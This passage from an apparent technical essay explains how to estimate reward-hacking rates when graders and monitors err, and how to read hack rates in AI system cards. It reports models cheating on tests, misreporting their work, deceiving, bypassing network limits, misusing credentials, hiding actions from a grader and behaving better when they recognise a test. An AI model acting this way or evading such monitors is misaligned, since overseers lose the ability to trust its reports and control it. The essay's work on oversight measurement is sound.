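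These intervals may even be too optimistic. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Violations were also far more common than the hacks in the running example. Reviewers read 333 of the 1,081 transcripts and verified 62 cases of access to the answer.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer or scanner must check without finding a violation to rule out a violation rate above 5%. If people check every apparent violation, human reviewers who catch 80% of violations need about 75 transcripts, and scanners that catch half need about 120. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 7,500 transcripts for the reviewers and 12,000 for the scanners.

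### Requiring two graders to agree

A second grader can cut the number of false alarms before anyone reads the flags. Suppose it has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. If the developer counted only episodes flagged by both graders, the count would include about 360 of the 500 hacks and 100 of the 999,500 clean episodes. Precision would rise from 4.3% to 78%, but the developer would miss 140 hacks instead of 50. Counting episodes flagged by either grader would miss only 10 hacks but raise almost 20,000 false alarms.

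Mohl and colleagues saw the same trade-off when detecting access to the answer. Counting a flag from either scanner gave 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity, while averaging the two scores and rounding down gave 39% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

The gain in precision shrinks quickly when the graders make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among judges that chose the better of two responses. Three judges from different providers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a separate group of ten open-weight judges, the errors overlapped so much that the group provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

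On the same benchmark, the average correlation between the errors of two frontier judges from different providers was 0.42. Between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, it was 0.07. If false alarms in the running example had these correlations, and both graders still flagged 360 hacks, the results would be:

| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms from both graders | Precision |
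|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 78% |
| 0.07 | 790 | 31% |
| 0.42 | 4,260 | 7.8% |

This suggests that a weaker grader of a different kind can be more useful as a second check than another frontier model. But the correlations come from a different task with much higher error rates, so a developer should measure the correlations on clean episodes from its own tasks.

Choosing a second grader from another provider may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer have more correlated errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one provider (0.40) as between providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialized decision models, and only small gains from using one after the other.

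### Counting missed hacks from the overlap

If two graders find mostly the same hacks, there are probably few left to find. Capture–recapture turns this idea into an estimate. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) discusses a version for printing errors that the mathematician George Pólya suggested. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and both find the same c, then:

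total ≈ a × b / c

The second proofreader found c of the a errors that the first one found, so the second proofreader's sensitivity is about c/a. Dividing b, the number of errors the second proofreader found, by c/a gives an estimate of the total number of errors.

In the running example, the first grader finds 450 hacks and the second finds 400. If the graders are independent, both find 360 of the same hacks, and the estimated total is 450 × 400 / 360, or 500. Reviewers have to confirm the hacks first, because using raw flags, with an overlap of 460, would give 10,445 × 10,395 / 460, or about 236,000 hacks.

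Now suppose the hacks that the first grader misses are also hard for the second. The second grader still finds 400 hacks, but only 10 of them are among the 50 that the first missed. The overlap is then 390 and the estimate is 462. The two graders have already found 460 hacks, so the developer would conclude that only about two are missing, when the true number is 40.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides a test with a known answer, using 30 documents and pieces of code with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of 102 errors, well below the true 150. Together the two models missed 65 errors, but the estimate implies they missed only 17.

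The confidence interval gives no warning of this. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces the bias in small samples:

total ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

It also gives 102 for Song's counts, with a 95% interval of about 88 to 115. The counts are approximate because Song matched the models' findings to the planted errors automatically, without checking the matches by hand.

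This bias appears even when two graders don't influence each other, as long as some hacks are easier for both to catch. Suppose 250 hacks are easy and each grader catches 90% of them, while another 250 are hard and each grader catches 10%. Each grader finds 250 hacks and the overlap is 205, so the estimate is 305 instead of the true 500. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 48% of factual errors on average but only 13% of errors involving missing context. GPT-5.4, when also shown the original request, caught 58% and 26%.

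Two sources are not enough to detect this dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, since checking for dependence always requires an additional source. For reward hacking, held-out tests are a natural third source because they work very differently from a language model reading a transcript.

Employee reports can be another source of evidence. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to report misbehavior that is easy to notice.

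### Latent-class models

A latent-class model estimates prevalence and the graders' error rates together, without any reference labels. It treats the true status of each episode as unknown and looks for the values that best explain how often the graders agree and disagree. If the two graders' errors are independent, then:

share flagged by both = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × prevalence + false-alarm rate₁ × false-alarm rate₂ × (1 − prevalence)

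The other three combinations of verdicts have similar equations. One run gives only three independent equations, because the four shares add up to 100%, but it has five unknowns, the prevalence and two error rates for each grader. Hui and Walter solved this by using two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three equations and only one unknown, which makes six equations and six unknowns.

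*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* applies the method to blood tests and lists its assumptions. The two populations must differ in prevalence, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the test results must be independent given the true disease status. The first two assumptions conflict when hacks are rare. Two ordinary runs probably have nearly the same prevalence of hacks, so the estimates would be very imprecise. A run with a deliberate loophole has many more hacks, but they may be easier or harder to catch, so the error rates may differ between runs.

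Small violations of independence also matter. In the running example, independent graders would have about 460 flagged episodes in common. A correlation of 0.07 between their false alarms raises this to about 1,150. A developer who knew both graders' error rates exactly but assumed independence would estimate about 1,460 hacks from that overlap. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often work in similar ways, or all catch severe cases more easily. Language models used as graders are likely to work in similar ways too, or to all catch obvious hacks more easily.

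*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested Hui and Walter's method on two machine-learning classifiers for breast tumors. The method estimated prevalences of 82% and 3.5% in two populations where the true figures were 64% and 12%. It may still be better than trusting one grader completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the results, but less than treating an imperfect test as perfect does.

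Running the same grader several times does not replace a second grader. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models ten times each whether a response matched a reference answer. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under the correction for clustered samples, n verdicts with correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand verdicts are equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent ones.

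The standard latent-class model for repeated verdicts assumes that the verdicts are independent, so it treats consistency as a sign of accuracy. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings that Zhang and Martinez tested. In the running example, if the grader raised the same 9,995 false alarms every time, the model would count them as hacks.

Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model instead gives each item its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution. A single extra parameter describes how strongly verdicts on the same item agree. Estimating this parameter reliably takes at least five verdicts per item. Identical verdicts contain no information about the error rates, however many there are.

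In Zhang and Martinez's tests, the 95% intervals for prevalence contained the true value about 90% of the time. Even for the best judges, with a J above 0.8, the prevalence estimate was off by 2.7 percentage points on average, which is 54 times the hack rate in the running example. When a developer needs only the overall rate and can label a random sample, they recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, because these methods rely on weaker assumptions.

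### Kinds of hack that nobody recognizes

Suppose the running example contained another 100 hacks of a kind that neither the graders nor the reviewers recognize. Reviewers would label any that were sampled as clean, and the overlap between the graders would not change. Every estimate in this section and its interval would therefore stay the same.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes the same limit in a search for relevant research papers. The researchers verified 316 eligible papers, seven of which were found by only one of the nine screening attempts, always a human one. But they checked only papers that at least one of their four main screening workflows had selected, so they could not count eligible papers that all four had missed.

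In open-ended reading, a person or a language model looks for anything strange instead of checking a list, which can uncover new kinds of hack. OpenAI found what it calls "calculator hacking" this way. GPT-5.1 was using its browser as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web, which nobody had predicted. Mohl and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,390 transcripts by the UK AI Security Institute, which found a model that had used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks.

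A random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs in 0.3% of episodes, but only a 39% chance if the behavior occurs in 0.05%. To find rarer behavior, the developer should start with episodes whose reward is hard to explain, such as those that failed the held-out tests.

After finding a new kind of hack, the developer can define it, build a grader for it and run that grader on the stored transcripts. The developer needs a new random sample to estimate how common the hack is, because the transcripts that led to the discovery were probably not typical.

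Mohl and colleagues note that scanners can't identify flaws that aren't visible in the transcript, such as faults in the scoring function. If a faulty scoring script accepts a wrong answer, the transcript may look like an honest attempt that succeeded. Finding these cases requires checking the scoring code or using a second scoring method that doesn't share the fault.

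## Reading the hack rates that laboratories publish

Readers outside a laboratory can't sample its episodes or test its grader. They have only the published rate and what the laboratory discloses about how it measured that rate. From this they can often put an upper limit on the number of false alarms the grader raised, but rarely on the number of hacks it missed.

### What the rates count

The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), and from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the training figures apply to both.

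| Model and behavior | Grader | Data | Share | Error rates given alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, attempts to bypass network restrictions | Claude Opus 4.6, using summaries | Sampled training episodes | 0.05% | None |
| Mythos Preview, successful bypasses | Claude Opus 4.6, using summaries | Sampled training episodes | 0.01% | None |
| Mythos Preview, escalating its access when blocked | Claude Opus 4.6, using summaries | Sampled training episodes | 0.2% | None |
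| Mythos 5.1, rewarded cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 | Agentic coding episodes in training | 0.06% | None |
| Mythos 5.1, attempted cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 | Training environments shared with recent models | About 20% | None |
| Mythos 5.1, false reports about its own work | Automated classifier | Training environments shared with earlier models | 0.18% | "High precision", no figure |
| Mythos 5.1, credential misuse | Automated classifier | Full training mix | 0.43% | Clear-cut cases only, no figure |
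| gpt-5-thinking, deceptive responses | Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Conversations representative of real use | 2.1% | 81% precision, 84% sensitivity |

The 0.01% for Mythos Preview and the 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 measure different things, so they don't show that successful hacking rose sixfold. The first figure covers all training episodes, but only hacks in which the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. The second covers any rewarded attempt to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, but only in agentic coding. Neither is a total hack rate. For example, a model that overwrote its own test, as in Countdown-Code, probably wouldn't count in either figure, because it wouldn't have obtained anything from outside.

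The graders also worked from different inputs. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training run. A tool built on Opus 4.6 summarized each transcript, then rated how surprising or concerning the summary was. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts. The summary can omit a hack, or the rating can miss one that the summary mentions. If the summaries mentioned 80% of bypass attempts and the tool flagged 80% of those, it would find 64% overall, and a true rate of 0.078% would appear as 0.05%.

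Some relevant evidence may not appear in the text. In one training episode, Anthropic found evidence in Mythos Preview's internal activations that the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions, though none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

For Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 looked for a defined behavior and then assessed whether the behavior had earned reward. Anthropic sampled episodes at every training step, so the 0.06% rate covers the whole run, not just the final model. The rate was roughly stable throughout, so it is less likely that hacking surged near the end while the average stayed low.

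### Limits without error rates

By the bound derived earlier, a flag rate of 0.06% means that the false-alarm rate on the same data was at most about 0.06%, which is a tight limit to get from a figure published without error rates. The grader in the running example could not produce a flag rate that low, because its false-alarm rate is 1%.

The true rate of rewarded cheating is much less certain. If every flag was a false alarm, it could be close to zero. If every flag was correct, it would be 0.067% at a sensitivity of 90%, 0.12% at 50% and 0.6% at 10%. We can't tell from the flag rate which of these is closest.

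Failed attempts are the most likely source of false alarms because they are common. Anthropic reports that the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shares with the most recent earlier models, and that Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. If 20% also holds for the episodes behind the 0.06% figure, the judge classified about one attempt in 330 as having earned reward. Misclassifying 0.3% of the failed attempts this way would be enough to produce every flag behind that figure.

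The developer can rule out many of these mistakes by checking which episodes earned reward. Episodes are harder to judge when the model looked for the answers, didn't find them, and then solved the task honestly. These earn full reward too, so the judge has to determine where the solution came from.

The attempt rate is also hard to interpret because, as Anthropic notes, whether such behavior is bad often depends heavily on the context. A model that searches the file system for a reference solution may be cheating on one task and doing sensible research on another. Lower grader error rates wouldn't settle what a flag on an attempt means if the definition doesn't distinguish these cases.

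Anthropic designed the classifier for false self-reports for high precision, and like the credential classifier, it flags only clear-cut cases. Such classifiers usually miss more cases, so their rates are closer to minimums than to estimates. If 90% of the flags for false self-reports were correct, Mythos 5.1 misreported its work in at least 0.16% of episodes in the shared environments, and borderline cases would add to that.

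The same reasoning applies to rates from internal use, which can be even lower. The Mythos Preview card reports clearly dishonest behavior by earlier versions of the model in under 0.0002% of completions, or one in 500,000. To support that figure, the monitor must have had almost no false alarms, or someone must have checked its flags. Either way, the monitor could still have missed most cases. Error rates for this kind of monitoring may appear in a different document from the rates themselves. The Mythos 5.1 card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for a description of its offline monitoring, and that report has a separate section on how Anthropic evaluated the monitoring. A sensitivity measured on internal use may not hold for training episodes.

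### When a report gives precision

OpenAI's older figures, from August 2025, allow more calculation. A monitor read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and flagged responses that seemed deceptive. It flagged about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% from o3, an earlier reasoning model. Using an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%.

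If 81% of the flags on gpt-5-thinking were correct, then 1.7% of all responses were flagged correctly and 0.4% were flagged wrongly. Dividing 1.7% by the sensitivity gives a deception rate of about 2.0%. The false flags came from the other 98% of responses, so the false-alarm rate was about 0.4%.

Such a monitor would be good enough for behavior that occurs in 2% of responses, but not for rare hacks. With the same error rates, it would catch 420 of the 500 hacks in the running example and raise about 4,070 false alarms, so its precision would be about 9%.

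The calculation assumes that the precision measured on the internal dataset also holds for real conversations, but the o3 figures cast doubt on this. If 81% of o3's flags were also correct, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.96%, more than twice as high. The monitor may have raised false alarms more often on o3, but it is at least as likely that its precision differed between the two models, because precision rises with the share of deceptive responses.

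The calculation would be sounder if OpenAI had given the share of deceptive conversations in the dataset. Then:

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × share / (1 − share)

Different shares lead to very different conclusions about gpt-5-thinking:

| Deceptive share of the dataset | False-alarm rate | Estimated deception rate | Precision on gpt-5-thinking | Precision at 0.05% prevalence |
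|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40% | 2.0% | 81% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.04% | 1.3% | 51% | 4% |
| 9% | 1.95% | 0.2% | 7% | 2% |

If half of the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, as in many test sets, the monitor's false-alarm rate on the dataset would be about 20%. Its rate on real conversations must have been lower, because it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. So either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or its clean conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones. If they were harder, we know only that the false-alarm rate in real use is at most about 2.1%. If the monitor's 84% sensitivity also holds in real use, it still gives an upper limit of 2.1% / 84%, or 2.5%, on the share of responses that were deceptive.

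OpenAI added a better kind of measurement to the card in April 2026. OpenAI used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to test how well a monitor could infer safety-relevant properties of gpt-5-thinking's behavior. It reported the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the true negative rate (specificity), neither of which depends on how common the behavior is. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

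The summary score, g-mean², is the product of the two rates, or the square of their geometric mean. Like balanced accuracy, it obscures the differences that matter when hacks are rare. The strict, running-example and lenient graders compared earlier all have a g-mean² of 0.89, although their precision differs greatly. Readers therefore need to look at the two rates separately.

### When comparisons survive grader error

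Comparing two models requires less information than estimating their absolute rates. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the false alarms cancel out of the difference between their flag rates. As noted earlier, that difference equals the true one times (sensitivity − false-alarm rate), which is at most 1, so the true difference is at least as large as the observed one. The lowest rewarded cheating rate among the earlier models was 0.12%, 0.06 percentage points above Mythos 5.1's. If the judge caught half of the cases, the true difference would be about 0.12 points.

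For the ratio of the hack rates, the sensitivity cancels out instead:

ratio of hack rates = (first flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (second flag rate − false-alarm rate)

False alarms add the same amount to both flag rates and pull their ratio toward 1, so the true ratio is also at least as large as the observed one. For flag rates of 0.12% and 0.06%:

| False-alarm rate on both models | Ratio of true rates |
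|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.05% | 7 |

If the grader's error rates were the same for every model, Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully at most half as often as any of the earlier models, whatever those rates were. Likewise, the flag rates for gpt-5-thinking and o3 differ by a factor of 2.3, and if the false-alarm rate were 0.4% for both, their true rates would differ by a factor of 2.6.

Using the same grader doesn't guarantee the same error rates on both models, and when hack rates are this low, small differences in those error rates can mislead. Suppose both models cheated in 0.05% of episodes and the grader caught 90% of the cases. A false-alarm rate of 0.015% on one model and 0.075% on the other would produce flag rates of 0.06% and 0.12%. Differences in sensitivity can have the same effect. If both models cheated in 0.15% of episodes and the grader raised no false alarms, catching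 40% of the cases by one model and 80% by the other would produce the same two flag rates.

The second possibility deserves some attention because Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models. A drop in the judge's sensitivity seems unlikely to explain the whole gap to the models with the highest rates, since sensitivity would have had to fall by a factor of more than seven to account for the difference between 0.44% and 0.06%. For the model at 0.12%, a drop by half would be enough. The card's 95% intervals don't account for such a change in sensitivity.

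A judge's leniency toward Claude models is less of a problem in this comparison because every model in it is a Claude model. If the judge overlooked the same fraction of cheating by each, the ratios would barely change. Such leniency would matter in a comparison with another company's models. According to Anthropic, no Claude model between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1 was more lenient toward transcripts labeled as Claude's, which suggests that Opus 4.8, the judge used here, doesn't have this bias.

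### When the environments differ

Each model trains on its own mix of environments, and the mix can affect the hack rate more than the model's own tendency to hack. Suppose two models both hack in 0.01% of episodes in ordinary environments and in 1% of episodes in environments with an obvious loophole. If the second kind makes up 5% of one model's training episodes and 20% of the other's, their overall hack rates will be about 0.06% and 0.21%.

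The credential figures for Mythos 5.1 are a real example. In a fixed set of environments that the earliest models in the comparison had also trained on, the classifier flagged every model in fewer than 0.01% of episodes and never flagged Mythos 5.1. Over the full training mix, it flagged Mythos 5.1 in 0.43% of episodes, so all of those flags came from outside the fixed set. The computer-use tasks that rewarded guessing passwords would also have been outside it if they were among the newer environments. In a separate evaluation with login screens and no credentials, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login in 100% of attempts, but that figure includes milder behavior than the classifier was built to flag.

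Anthropic deals with this partly by comparing models on shared environments. The rate of false self-reports in those environments fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Across each model's full mix of environments, it fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5. The shared environments give the fairer comparison, but they can miss problems, as the credential figures show. A reader who saw only the shared-environment results would wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.1 had no problem with credentials.

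A developer can also run both models on the same tasks after training. Anthropic did this when it measured how often models mention a grader in their reasoning. It took tasks from 16 coding environments, compared Mythos 5.1's training transcripts with new samples from Claude Opus 5, and had the same judge read both. It also split training episodes by length, because models mentioned graders much more often in longer coding episodes and the typical length changed during training. For reward hacking, matching the tasks would likewise remove differences in task mix, and splitting by length would remove some of the differences in how hard the episodes are to judge.

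In internal use, conditions can change along with the model. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may be slightly more inclined than Mythos 5 to distort the user's request when instructing other agents, but it notes that changes to its own safeguards and instructions may explain the difference in frequency.

Even identical tasks can give a misleading comparison if one model recognizes them as a test. In one environment, peralice found that Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned a behavior benchmark, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 therefore cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. These results are tentative, and peralice suggests that much of Fable 5.2's improvement comes from recognizing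 certain kinds of test, because it still exploited a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the Mythos 5.2 card for reporting how often the model recognizes a test while giving little or no indication of whether that awareness made it behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge gave 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioral audit a score of 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 requires that the awareness shaped something the model did, so the 43% leaves out transcripts where the model noticed the test but the judge saw no effect. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't tell how far to adjust a hack rate measured in the same kind of test.

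Grader errors matter much less in tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome, OpenAI classified 17% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. A 1% false-alarm rate would hardly change either figure. But both figures cover only impossible tasks, so a reader can't infer anything about ordinary use without knowing how often such tasks occur.

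### Episodes that nobody graded

A published rate also leaves out whatever the developer didn't search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search for these transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Even a perfect grader would have missed that incident, because its transcript was never scanned.

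Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four out of four known cases is reassuring, but so small a test is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%, in which case a few more incidents could remain. The four cases also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they were probably similar and provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Random checks of the unflagged transcripts would not rule out further incidents. If people read 10,000 of those 472 million and found nothing, up to about 140,000 incidents could still remain. For events this rare, the developer has to rely on knowing which transcripts could contain an incident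 and on planting realistic test cases among them.

### What to disclose

A reader could check most of the published rates discussed here, or at least put useful limits on them, if developers reported the following:

- The definition of a hack, including whether failed attempts count, and whether the rate is per episode, per response or per completion.
- The number of episodes graded, how the developer sampled them, and which environments and stages of training it left out.
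- The grader's model, prompt and threshold, and whether it saw the full transcript, the model's reasoning, a summary or the recorded reward.
- The number of flags before any human review, how many of them people read, and how many they confirmed.
- The grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, with the counts behind them and the source of the test episodes. A developer that reports precision should also give the share of hacks in the test set.
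- How many unflagged episodes people read, how they chose them, and how many hacks they found.
- Whether the flags affected training, and whether the developer measured the error rates again afterwards.
- For comparisons between models, the rates on shared environments as well as on each full mix, and the grader's error rates on each model separately.
- An estimate of the true rate, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates.
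- The rate that would have changed a decision about training or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar request about the biology tests on the Mythos 5.2 card, where scores rose but readers don't know what score would have triggered the next threshold.

Some of this, especially the exact prompt, could help a model or its users evade the grader. A developer could give the prompt to an outside auditor and still publish the counts, which reveal very little about how the grader works.

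For the running example, the developer could report in a few lines that the grader flagged 10,445 of 1,000,000 episodes, 12,500 of 1,250,000 clean control episodes and 180 of 200 known hacks. The report would also give the resulting estimate of the hack rate, 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.08%. A reader who suspected that the grader raised false alarms more often on the run than on the controls could then redo the calculation with a different false-alarm rate.
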